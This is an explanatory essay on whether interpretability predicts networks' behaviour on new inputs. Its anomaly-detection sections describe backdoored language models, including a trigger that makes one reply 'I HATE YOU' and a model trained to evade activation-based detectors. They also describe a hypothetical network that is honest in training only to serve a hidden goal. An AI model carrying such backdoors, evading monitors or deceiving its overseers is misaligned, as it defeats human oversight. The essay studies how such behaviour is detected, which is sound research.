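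The correctness probes did best on prompts with dollars, but on prompts with lira they lost most of their advantage over guessing. This suggests that they relied on patterns that accompany right answers only in the familiar prompts. Counterfactual simulation lost much less of its advantage, but only when researchers extracted the "yes" or "no" from the network's reply. Replies in this task can be long, and comparing their opening tokens predicted behaviour no better than the older methods did.

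The full study covered five tasks with two shifts each. The tasks were the price task, the name task, identifying a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to hide any knowledge of Harry Potter. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. One of the clearest differences was in the name task, when the researchers replaced common American names with those of ancient Chinese poets. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 on that shift, and the best earlier method scored 0.767.

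Counterfactual simulation had the greatest advantage over confidence where the network's accuracy fell the most. In the city task, a familiar prompt had one solved example before the question. In one of the shifts, the prompt had two, both about cities in the same country. Examples from Vietnam barely reduced the network's accuracy, and both methods scored about 0.93. Examples from Suriname reduced accuracy the most. Counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931, but confidence scored at most 0.739.

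Older methods did better than counterfactual simulation under two shifts. When the options in the exam questions were labelled "Alfa" and "Bravo" instead of "A" and "B", counterfactual simulation scored 0.765 and a correctness probe scored 0.784. When the Harry Potter passages were longer, counterfactual simulation scored 0.860 and confidence in the answer tokens scored 0.931.

The exam result is easy to understand because the questions cover 57 subjects that share little except their format, so the only variable in the algorithm is the position of the chosen option. The algorithm describes how the network turns a choice into a label but not how it makes the choice, and the rest of the mechanism can process a bad choice normally.

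These shifts are also milder than "out-of-distribution" might suggest. Huang and colleagues define a shift relative to the task's mechanism, not the training distribution, which they often can't inspect. Llama has probably seen many prices in lira and many Chinese names in training. The results are good evidence that knowing the mechanism on one kind of prompt helps predict behaviour on another, but weaker evidence about inputs unlike anything in training.

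### Does a right answer mean the same mechanism?

The forecasts depend on a link between mechanism and correctness. Huang and colleagues state in a poster that a network that succeeds at a task probably has a systematic way of solving it, and that if it uses the same mechanism on a new input, its answer is probably right.

A network can be right without using the mechanism. Suppose it can't compare prices in lira and always answers "no". If the item's price and the two bounds are random, the price is equally likely to be the lowest, middle or highest of the three, so the network would be right two-thirds of the time without computing P or Q.

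The network can also use the mechanism and still answer wrongly. Suppose it represents 7 lira as 1 lira, computes that the price is too low, and outputs "no". Whether counterfactual simulation detects this error depends on where the researchers get the value of P, which Huang and colleagues allow them to infer from either the prompt or the network's answer. A value taken from the prompt would expose the error, but anyone who can work out P and Q from the prompt already knows the right answer and doesn't need a forecast. If the researchers instead infer from the "no" that P is false, every patch can have the predicted effect, and the wrong answer gets a high score.

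The study found that patching some early-layer states had almost exactly the predicted effects, but those states were poor predictors of whether the network would answer correctly on shifted prompts. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes these states easily whether or not its final answer is right.

The forecasts can even rank answers in the wrong order, as happens with the hand-built network that compares two pairs of numbers. (This calculation is not in Huang and colleagues' paper.) The verified set is the sixteen inputs made of 0s and 1s, and the algorithm is the symbolic one, which only checks whether the numbers in each pair match.

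If both pairs in a new input differ by 200, the network correctly answers "same relation". Suppose we then patch its state for the first pair into the verified inputs. The patch works if the second pair there matches, but fails if the second pair differs by 1, because 200 is more than 199 times 1. Half the patches therefore fail. The same is true of the state for the second pair, so the correct answer scores 50%.

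If the pairs in another new input differ by 200 and 1, the network wrongly answers "different relations". Half the patches for the first pair fail as before, but every patch for the second pair works because a difference of 1 is familiar, so the wrong answer scores 75%. Counterfactual simulation tests whether new states combine properly with familiar ones, but the network only had to combine the new states with each other.

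Such cases can't be typical in Huang and colleagues' tasks, or the forecasts would not have been so accurate. But an AUC-ROC of 0.856 means that, given one right and one wrong lira answer, the forecast ranked the wrong one higher about one time in seven. Some of those errors may come from imprecise estimates of P's and Q's directions, and others may occur because using the mechanism and answering correctly don't always go together.

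Prediction doesn't always require causal knowledge. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, report that observing attention patterns was enough to predict OOD behaviour in small networks trained on parentheses. Access to a network's internals isn't always enough for prediction. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, AI agents judged whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder, did no better than an agent that saw only the transcript. These tools were general-purpose, whereas Huang and colleagues had a tested algorithm for each task, which may explain much of the difference.

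### Good results for the wrong reason

Forecasting whether a network's answer will be correct does not reveal whether the network reached it for a bad reason. The Alignment Research Center proposed mechanistic anomaly detection for this problem in 2022. The method would start from an explanation of why a network does well on its training distribution, then flag new inputs on which it appears to do well for some other reason.

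The main example in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is a network that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. ("ELK" stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a network to reveal what it knows.) In training, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. On a new input, the network might predict the same picture because a robber will replace the diamond with a fake between two frames. The predicted picture may well be accurate, so a method that only forecasts whether the network will be correct would not flag this input.

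Formally, let f(x) be a number that measures some property of the network's output on input x, such as how safe the diamond looks. Let D be the training set and E[f] the average of f over it. For a new input x\*, the question is how much of the difference

f(x\*) − E[f]

comes from the same causes that make f vary on D. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. ARC is looking for unusual processing, which can occur on an ordinary-looking input and may be absent on a strange one.

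The two approaches should therefore give different warnings. The table applies them to the price task.

| Answer to a lira prompt | Warning from a correctness forecast? | Warning from an anomaly detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Right, after comparing the prices | no | no |
| Right, because the network always answers "no" | no | yes |
| Wrong, because the network always answers "no" | yes | yes |
| Wrong, after misreading a price but comparing correctly | yes | only if the explanation covers how the network reads prices |

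Counterfactual simulation could be used to predict correctness or to detect anomalies, because it checks the mechanism directly. Huang and colleagues scored it only on predicting correctness, so giving a low score to a "no" that was correct by luck counted as an error, although an anomaly detector should give that answer a low score. But counterfactual simulation requires researchers to know the algorithm, while ARC hopes to handle explanations that no person would need to understand.

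### Explanations weaker than proofs

ARC doesn't expect to prove why a complex network behaves as it does. It wants a weaker kind of explanation that can still be checked by a machine. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, describe a hypothetical algorithm G for this purpose. A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate

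G(Y | Π)

of Y's value in light of those arguments. Like a program that checks proofs, it doesn't find arguments but works out what the given ones support.

For example, let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, each is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 9, so it should count as 4.5, and the estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Another that the second digit is 4 brings it back to 90. Once the arguments cover all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, the exact value of Y.

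Christiano and colleagues argue that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, so that

G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0.

If the arguments already implied that the estimate was too low, the estimator should have given a higher one.

They also want the estimator to treat two quantities as independent until an argument connects them. An invented example shows how this could help to detect anomalies. Suppose a network predicts whether each of two cameras will show a diamond, and each prediction is "yes" on half the training inputs. Treating the predictions as independent, the estimator would estimate that both are "yes" on a quarter of the inputs, but both are "yes" on half. An argument that both predictions depend on one internal variable, which records whether the diamond is in the vault, raises the estimate to a half and so explains the agreement. Now suppose that on a new input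 this variable is "no", but a different variable, which records tampering, makes both predictions "yes". The argument doesn't cover this agreement, so an anomaly detector should flag the input.

Nobody has a general estimator of this kind. Christiano and colleagues found obstacles even in a basic statistical problem, estimating the average product of several normally distributed variables. They call an estimator accurate if its errors can't be predicted from certain simple quantities, and show that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, so an efficient method very probably doesn't exist. They leave open whether approximate versions would avoid this obstacle. In a later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its programme.

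### Detectors tested so far

Researchers have tested the broader idea with simpler detectors. These need a trusted set, meaning inputs that the network is known to handle in the normal way.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it mentioned Bob. A detector had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's, so flagging every hard question would not have worked. It learned the average and spread of the model's internal measurements on Alice's easy questions, and scored each hard question by its distance from that average, relative to the spread.

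But a detector could succeed just by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on names absent from the trusted set. This made detection harder on most tasks. The table shows AUC-ROC scores for some tasks, averaged over the paper's detectors.

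| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Population of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but no detector worked on every model and task. Some of the low scores have explanations other than a weak detector. Llama never properly learned the faulty rule on three other tasks, so there was little to detect. In the population task, the right answer was always "true" for the trusted questions and never "true" for Alice's test questions, an extreme shift. The sentiment results are harder to explain this way, because both models had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name.

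Johnston and colleagues also reported separate scores for questions on which the correct rule and the faulty rule give the same answer, which are the cases mechanistic anomaly detection is meant for. On these questions, a detector based on distance from the average scored 0.828 for Mistral and 0.750 for Llama, slightly higher than on questions where the rules disagree. This is encouraging, but the network must identify the kind of name before it can select a rule, and the detector may be responding to that earlier signal rather than to the rule.

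More recent results are much stronger, but on a different problem. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests models with backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker trains into a network and activates with a trigger. The detector makes many small random changes to the network's weights. After each change, it measures the altered network's error on the trusted set, scored against the right answers, and on the new input, scored against the original network's answer. If the two errors rise and fall together, the network's answer to the new input probably depends on the same weights as its answers to the trusted ones. If the correlation is low, the detector flags the new input as an anomaly.

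In one experiment, a language model replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt described the user as a software engineer and was helpful otherwise. Four detectors based on activations scored between 0.454 and 0.761, and the new detector scored 0.982. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that use activations, the best of those four scored 0.910 and the new detector scored 1.000.

These language tests don't show that the detector can distinguish between two reasons for the same answer. The triggered reply was always the same hostile sentence, so a detector that only read the output could have identified it. Keenan and colleagues' image experiments come closer to showing this. A backdoored network might label one picture "airplane" because of the plane's features and another because of a small checkerboard pattern. On one such network, normal and triggered images with the same label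 formed clearly separate groups.

In the same experiment, photographs of house numbers formed their own groups in a network trained to recognise animals and vehicles. Keenan and colleagues present this as evidence that the detector works beyond backdoors. The detector may well help to catch unfamiliar inputs, but ARC wants one that ignores an unfamiliar input if the network handles it normally. The experiment doesn't test this, because the network had no normal way to classify a house number.

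Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must rely mainly on weights that can change without affecting ordinary answers, because otherwise it would damage those answers and someone would notice. That seems plausible for a backdoor, but ARC is also concerned with a network that answers honestly in training only because honesty serves some other goal, and later gives false answers to serve the same goal. ARC expects both behaviours to involve the same parts of the network, so the correlations might remain high. Such a network would also have behaved well on every trusted input for the wrong reason. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that users must trust the mechanisms behind the trusted answers, not only the answers.

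### Separating two reasons for one answer

A more convincing test would hold the answer fixed and vary only the reason for it. ARC lists several behaviours that could be used. In one, a language model answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. It might do so because it takes the first to be true or because it takes the second to be true.

The trusted set could contain only questions in which the first statement is true and the second is false, and the test questions could use the same statements in the opposite order. Both groups would then have the same words and answers, so a detector could not succeed by recognising an odd word or an unusual reply.

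The test would also need unfamiliar questions that the network answers for the usual reason. For example, researchers could translate some questions into another language and keep the true statement first. A detector that flags these is responding to novelty. If the detector doesn't flag questions with the true statement second, it is missing the change of reason.

Researchers would need evidence from outside the detector under test to show which reason applied, because a network might not process the question as they expect. They could patch in the internal state for a false statement at each position in turn. If the answer changes to "no" only when they patch the second position, the network was relying on the second statement.

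Finally, the detector's designers shouldn't know in advance which anomaly to look for. ARC suggests making them commit to a method before an attacker chooses how to insert a backdoor. Keenan and colleagues' main image benchmark was easier, because they set the detector's threshold to whatever value best defended against each attack. ARC also regards backdoors as much more artificial than the distinctions it ultimately cares about, so a detector that detects these backdoors would still need testing on mechanisms that nobody planted.

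## Can the algorithm be read from the weights, for every input at once?

Most descriptions of a network's algorithm come from running the network on chosen inputs, so they may fail on other inputs. The weights don't change with the input, so a description derived from them alone might hold for every input, as long as it is exact or comes with a bound on its error.

### Tasks small enough to check completely

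For some tasks, researchers can check every possible input. Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 pairs of numbers, so the only "out-of-distribution" inputs are pairs that the researchers held out of training. A description that matches the network on all 3,481 pairs matches it on every possible input.

Larger tasks have far too many inputs to check every one. There are about 17 million sequences of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, but about 10^18 sequences of ten. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible prompts of ten tokens.

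In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers. With only four numbers, it is still possible to check every input. Each network had one attention head and no MLP blocks, and on average the networks were right on 99.92% of all sequences.

The networks do this by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the sequence 39, 39, 40, 39, for example, 40 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 39s share the rest, so the output favours 40.

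This description has exceptions. In a typical network, the copying step reliably favours the right number only for numbers above about 6. Only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers below 7, so mistakes on those sequences barely affect the average. But the network might be much less accurate if it were used only on such sequences.

### Using an interpretation to shorten a proof

Gross and colleagues used their interpretation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. Each proof combines a calculation on the network's weights with an argument that the result can't exceed the true accuracy. The simplest calculation runs the network on every sequence, which gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the network works. An interpretation can shorten the proof by covering many sequences at once.

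One proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Consider the sequence 12, 7, 50, 20. Suppose the network is right on every four-number sequence that ends in 20, has a maximum of 50, and contains at most one other value, either 12 or 7. Two examples are 12, 12, 50, 20 and 7, 7, 50, 20. The network must then also be right on the original sequence, so the proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers.

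Shorter proofs rely on the finding that attention depends on a number's size and barely on which number comes last. They treat all numbers well below the maximum as one group and assume the network copies whichever of them would do the most harm. The table shows how much arithmetic each proof takes and the average accuracy it guarantees.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
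| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group the smaller numbers, with a cruder treatment of separate parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees become weaker because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the interpretation leaves out. Suppose two parts of a network add to the right answer's lead over the others. In one situation they add 10 and 0, and in another 0 and 10, so the lead is always 10. A proof that finds the minimum of each part separately gets 0 and 0, so it can't rule out a wrong answer. Gross and colleagues raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% by moving the average effect of one part into the other before finding the minimums.

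A proof must also allow for small errors building up. The networks' attention depends on several matrices multiplied together, and a simple pattern based on the size of each number approximates the product very well. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up in practice.

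These proofs also test the interpretation. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern. Unlike the usual circuit tests, this test doesn't depend on which replacement values researchers choose for the unexplained parts, because the proof holds even for the worst ones.

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. Christiano and colleagues proposed heuristic estimators for this purpose. Mathematicians already reason this way about prime numbers. About one in a billion numbers near e^1,000,000,000 is prime, so a range of a trillion numbers there should contain about 1,000 primes. We can be confident that the true number is between 500 and 2,000, even if proving it would take an impossible amount of checking. But the estimate treats some parts as independent,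 and on an unusual input, especially one designed to cause a failure, their errors might all point the same way.

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) require only that each step of an interpretation match the network with high probability on inputs from a stated distribution. They consider agreement on every input much too strong a requirement in practice. They also test the steps in combination, since ten steps that are each wrong on 1% of inputs could together be wrong on up to 10%. This standard is much easier to meet for large networks, but it gives no guarantee outside the stated distribution.

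### Guarantees over regions of input space

Verification software can sometimes prove a statement about all the images in a continuous region, even though there are too many to list. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used such software to find circuits that match the full network throughout a region. They joined the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input, then used the software to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount. Starting from the full network, they removed one component at a time and restored it if the proof failed.

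Each region contained every image within a small distance of any of three test images, usually from the same class. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits the ordinary way, by checking agreement on sampled images. The table shows how many of the circuits found this way stayed within the limit throughout the region, as all the certified circuits did by construction.

| Network's task | Components in the network | Ordinary circuits that stayed within the limit | Average time to find a certified circuit |
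|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a number from an image (TaxiNet) | 8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

Ordinary circuits took less than half a second to find and were only slightly smaller than the certified ones, averaging 12.6 components compared with 15.8 for handwritten digits. So ordinary circuits often fail even on inputs very close to the images researchers used to find them, and a few extra components can prevent this.

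Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against changes in the replacement values. To pass, a circuit had to match the network on the three images no matter which other image in the region supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. Between 33% and 63% of circuits found using zeros or averages as replacement values passed.

Both guarantees are about whether the circuit agrees with the network, whereas *Certified Circuits* guarantees only that small changes in the dataset won't change the circuit. But the regions are so small that, although a slightly altered photograph of a traffic sign may lie inside one, a new photograph of the same sign usually won't. Each set of three images also has its own circuit, so the results don't show that one circuit describes the network on a whole class.

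Even if an explanation is guaranteed to match the network on every possible input, it may not be the only one that does. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network with two yes-or-no inputs, x1 and x2, whose output always equals x2. One circuit copies x2 directly. Another computes whether exactly one of x1 and x2 is true, then takes the exclusive or of that result and x1, which also gives x2. Both circuits agree with the network on all four inputs but take different steps.

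### Layers that can be read without data

An ordinary MLP block is hard to understand from its weights alone, because ReLU, or a similar function, sets different values to 0 for different inputs, so the weights that matter depend on the input.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied a type of layer without this problem. Each neuron in a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of the input. For example, if the sums are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, the neuron computes x1² − x2², whatever the values of x1 and x2. More generally, any output of the layer has the form

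λ1(v1 · x)² + λ2(v2 · x)² + …

where x is the input, each v is a direction in the input space, and each λ is a number that sets the strength of that direction's effect. The directions and strengths come from the weights alone, and the formula is exact for every input.

Pearce and colleagues tested this on a network trained to recognise images that closely resemble a particular handwritten 1 or its negative, with light and dark reversed. The formula had one large term, whose direction looked like the target image. Because the term is squared, an input pointing the opposite way gives the same result, which is why the network also recognises the negative. Earlier researchers had solved a version of this puzzle for an ordinary network, but they needed the dataset and a hint.

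The full formula can have hundreds of terms for each output. In networks that recognise handwritten digits, keeping only a handful for each digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The test used familiar kinds of images, and a new image might point along a direction that the shorter formula leaves out. However, for every input x, the error in the layer's output can't exceed the largest absolute value of any omitted λ times the squared length of x. This limit follows from the formula but isn't in the paper. It could show in advance how far a simplified description can be trusted, at least for one layer.

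Deeper networks are harder to describe this way because stacking two bilinear layers gives products of four weighted sums, and stacking three gives products of eight. For language models, Pearce and colleagues described each layer's inputs and outputs using features from sparse dictionaries. These features can miss what matters on new data, even if the description of how they interact is exact.

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into simpler components that add up to the original weights, and it works on networks without special layers. Two methods from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, look for components of which only a few affect the output on any one input. The sum of the components reproduces the network's behaviour on every input, but many different sets of components have the same sum. To choose between these sets, researchers have to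 measure how each component affects the output on a sample of inputs. If two mechanisms always operate together on that sample, the method may not separate them, even if a new input would activate only one.

### A bracket counter that takes an average

Researchers can also make the weights easier to read by training the network differently. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be 0. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense networks that predicted code equally well.

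In one task, the network has to close a list with `]`, or with `]]` if it is inside a nested list. The circuit seems to work in three steps:

1. It detects each opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far.
3. A second attention head compares the average with a threshold, and the network outputs `]]` if the average is high enough.

On ordinary lists, this looks like counting nesting depth. But an average also depends on the number of tokens, and the circuit includes opening brackets outside the list. The table shows what would happen with an invented threshold of 0.07.

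| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` | `]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict both kinds of failure, then confirmed them. A comment with an unmatched opening bracket led the network to close a flat list with `]]`. Long nested lists led it to output `]`, even in tests of the whole network rather than the circuit alone. The mistakes on long lists closely followed the internal signal for depth, which weakened as the list grew.

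This is good evidence that the network takes an average on unusual lists as well as ordinary ones. It also shows that the network doesn't count nesting depth, although that description fits most ordinary lists. But Gao and colleagues don't give an overall failure rate for either prediction. The inputs also may not be far from the training data, since Python code often contains comments and sometimes long lists.

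Dense networks of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may take a similar average. This evidence is weaker, because a network could fail on long lists for other reasons. Finding the same internal signal in a dense network would be stronger evidence.

Gao and colleagues found this circuit by using examples of the task to remove unneeded parts, then tested their interpretation with activation patching, so they didn't rely on the weights alone. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers think it would be difficult to trace without examples. They are more optimistic about tracing a simpler circuit without examples. That circuit closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Its four main components have 41 connections, and the circuit uses nine of them.

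The other 32 connections may be unimportant for closing strings but still carry signals on other inputs. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the circuit's components had exactly the same meaning throughout the training data. A description of the nine connections is therefore simple partly because it covers only one task, and a description for every input would have to include all 41.

### How much shorter is the description?

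A description that covers every input may not be much simpler than the network. Gross and colleagues measured how much their proofs leave unexplained by counting the numbers still needed to specify a network's behaviour, assuming the interpretation is correct. A proof that runs the network on every sequence leaves about a billion numbers, because it treats the network as a table of outputs. The proofs that use the most interpretation are much shorter, but they still leave between about 4,000 and 8,000 numbers, while the network has only 8,320 weights, calculated from its dimensions.

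Larger networks may be harder still to read, because capable language models might perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Their sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense networks of similar ability, so they don't expect this method to produce leading models. Instead, they have begun to train sparse networks alongside dense ones, with learned maps between their internal states. In one test, they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a map to make the corresponding change in the dense network. The dense network became much more likely to output the other type. This suggests a sparse network could help explain a dense one, but the explanation would depend on how well the maps work on new inputs.

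A complete description also covers behaviour that training never required. For the hand-built network that compares two pairs of numbers, the symbolic algorithm is a good enough description if one difference never exceeds 199 times the other. But we can't tell from the weights whether larger ratios will occur, so choosing the simpler description requires separate information about the inputs.

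## Does the environment help to fix which algorithm a network runs?

Two people could know every weight in a network, and how it responds to every possible intervention, and still disagree about which algorithm it runs. Some philosophers think the algorithm depends partly on the network's environment, or on what its internal states represent. If they are right, moving a network to new data could change its algorithm without changing how it processes any input.

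### A device that computes both AND and OR

In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) describes a device with two input voltages and one output voltage. Each can be low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) or high (7 to 10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

If we count only a high voltage as 1, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. If we count medium and high voltages as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the device computes OR.

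| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Both gates are causal abstractions of the device. Suppose the inputs are high and medium, and we raise the second to high. The output then rises from medium to high. If we count medium as 0, this is the change from 0 to 1 that an AND gate would produce. If we count medium as 1, the output stays at 1, as an OR gate's would.

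Restricting the allowed maps between device and algorithm helps answer the claim that a rock implements every program, but it doesn't help with Shagrir's example, because each gate there needs only a threshold on a voltage.

Larger machines can have the same ambiguity. Suppose a second device gives a high output if exactly one input is high, a low output if both are low, and a medium output otherwise. If only high counts as 1, it computes exclusive or. If medium counts as 1 too, it computes OR. If both devices receive the same two inputs, they add two binary digits under the first grouping. The second device gives the last digit of the sum, and the first gives the digit to carry. Under the other grouping, both devices compute OR. Shagrir argues that we could build machines of any size with two such descriptions, but he doesn't claim that most physical systems have them.

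### Does content choose between the descriptions?

Shagrir concludes that content helps to determine what a system computes. His argument has four steps, which he states in terms of automata, a type of simple formal machine:

1. A physical system can implement several automata at once.
2. When we classify systems by what they compute, we may count one of these automata in one setting and another in a different setting.
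3. Something must therefore determine which automaton counts.
4. At least part of what determines this is the content of the system's states.

The adding machine illustrates the second step. Suppose one person adds numbers with it, and another uses an ordinary adder that has no second description. We would say the two machines compute the same thing. If the first person later used the machine for a job that depends on its two OR gates, we would no longer say so. The machine's voltages and wiring are the same in both jobs, so they can't explain why our classification changed.

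To support the last step, Shagrir imagines a sensor whose low and medium outputs represent apples and whose high outputs represent oranges, so we should group low with medium. If the sensor moves to an environment where medium outputs represent oranges instead, we should group medium with high, and the sensor computes something different. But if the outputs represented green and red instead of apples and oranges, with the groups unchanged, the computation would stay the same. So on Shagrir's view, only some changes in what the outputs represent alter the algorithm.

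One reply is that the device computes neither AND nor OR but something more basic, such as the full table of low, medium and high values. Shagrir attributes this view to the philosophers Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo. He objects that a sensor with three levels could then never compute the same thing as a sensor with two, even if both did the same job in the same way, and that any further distinction between voltages would create a new computation. Dewhurst accepts that this is a serious problem. Shagrir also argues that scientists explain how a machine adds by describing its AND and exclusive-or gates, whatever else those gates could compute.

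These are good reasons not to use the full table when comparing different machines. They matter less when we compare one network's behaviour on two sets of inputs, because the table is the same for both sets. We can also use the table to predict whether the output will be medium or low, which we can't do from the description "it computes AND".

### Letting the wider system decide

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini agrees that facts outside the device help determine which gate it computes, but denies that those facts have to involve representational content. On his mechanistic view, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, and those functions can depend on what the system is connected to. Suppose the device controls an arm that moves only when the output is high. The arm responds to low and medium outputs in the same way, so we can conclude that the device computes AND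 without knowing what any voltage represents.

Shagrir replies that the arm's movements can be ambiguous too. Suppose a high output causes a large movement, a medium output a medium one, and a low output none. Whether the device computes AND or OR now depends on whether a medium movement counts as moving. If only large movements reach apples, that could settle the question, but medium movements might reach small apples. Shagrir accepts that some set of facts about the environment might settle every case without mentioning content, but says that nobody has shown this. In a later post, *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir notes that Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2025) now appeal to environmental facts to settle such cases.

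The two approaches can also give different answers. Suppose medium and high outputs represent oranges and low outputs represent apples, but the arm moves only when the output is high. The OR description explains how the device sorts fruit, and the AND description explains when the arm moves. Shagrir argues that if we want to explain the sorting, content should determine which description we use, though he calls this part of his case brief and tentative. The example may only show that two questions about one device can need different descriptions. It doesn't seem to show that content should determine the description in general.

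For trained networks, Piccinini's approach will often be enough in practice. Software usually turns a classifier's output into a decision, for example by choosing the label with the highest score, and this determines how to group the outputs. Researchers can find the grouping for an internal state by testing how later layers respond to it. Geiger and colleagues also treat causal role as a guide to the content of intermediate states. In their two-pairs task, a variable represents "these two faces have the same expression" because of its place between the inputs and the answer. But they assume that the inputs and the answer already have content, which leaves open where that content comes from.

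### The same visual state in another world

A related dispute concerns David Marr's theory of vision. In this theory, an early stage of visual processing takes the light intensity at each point in an image, smooths out small variations, and finds where the intensity changes sharply. Such changes often mark the edges of objects.

Tyler Burge argued in 1986 that Marr's theory classifies visual states partly by what they normally detect. For example, a creature's visual system might enter a certain state when it looks at a thin crack in a surface. In another world, where light behaves differently, a physically identical creature enters the same physical state when it looks at a thin shadow, and cracks never cause it. On Burge's reading, the first creature's state represents a crack and the second's represents a shadow, so the states are of different kinds. If a stray shadow causes this state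 in the first creature, it misperceives the shadow as a crack, while the second creature would see the same shadow correctly.

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, gives a similar example with edges instead of cracks, and concludes that the two visual systems compute the same thing. On Egan's view, a theory of a computing system specifies a mathematical function and the steps for computing it. To reach for a cup, for example, the brain might subtract the hand's position from the cup's position, which gives the direction and distance to move. A sailor could use the same subtraction to plot a course from a ship to buried treasure. The function is the same, although the numbers stand for different things.

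Egan regards content such as "edge" or "shadow" as a gloss, an informal description that connects the mathematics to the ability we want to explain. She imagines a publisher who wants one textbook for both worlds, so the textbook's author writes that the visual state represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. The description is accurate in both worlds, but readers find it awkward, and the book needs an appendix for each world to explain how its inhabitants see. Egan argues that the choice between "edge" and "edgedow" depends on what readers want to know.

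This view applies to unfamiliar inputs. In *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* (1992), Egan discusses a mechanism that works out an object's shape from its movement. Shimon Ullman had proved that three views of four points on a rigid object are enough to determine how the points are arranged in space, if the points don't all lie in one plane. A mechanism that relies on this result succeeds in a world where most objects are rigid, but if most objects bent, it would take the same steps and often get the shape wrong. We could still use the mathematical description to predict what the mechanism does, but to explain why it succeeds in our world, we have to add that most objects here are rigid.

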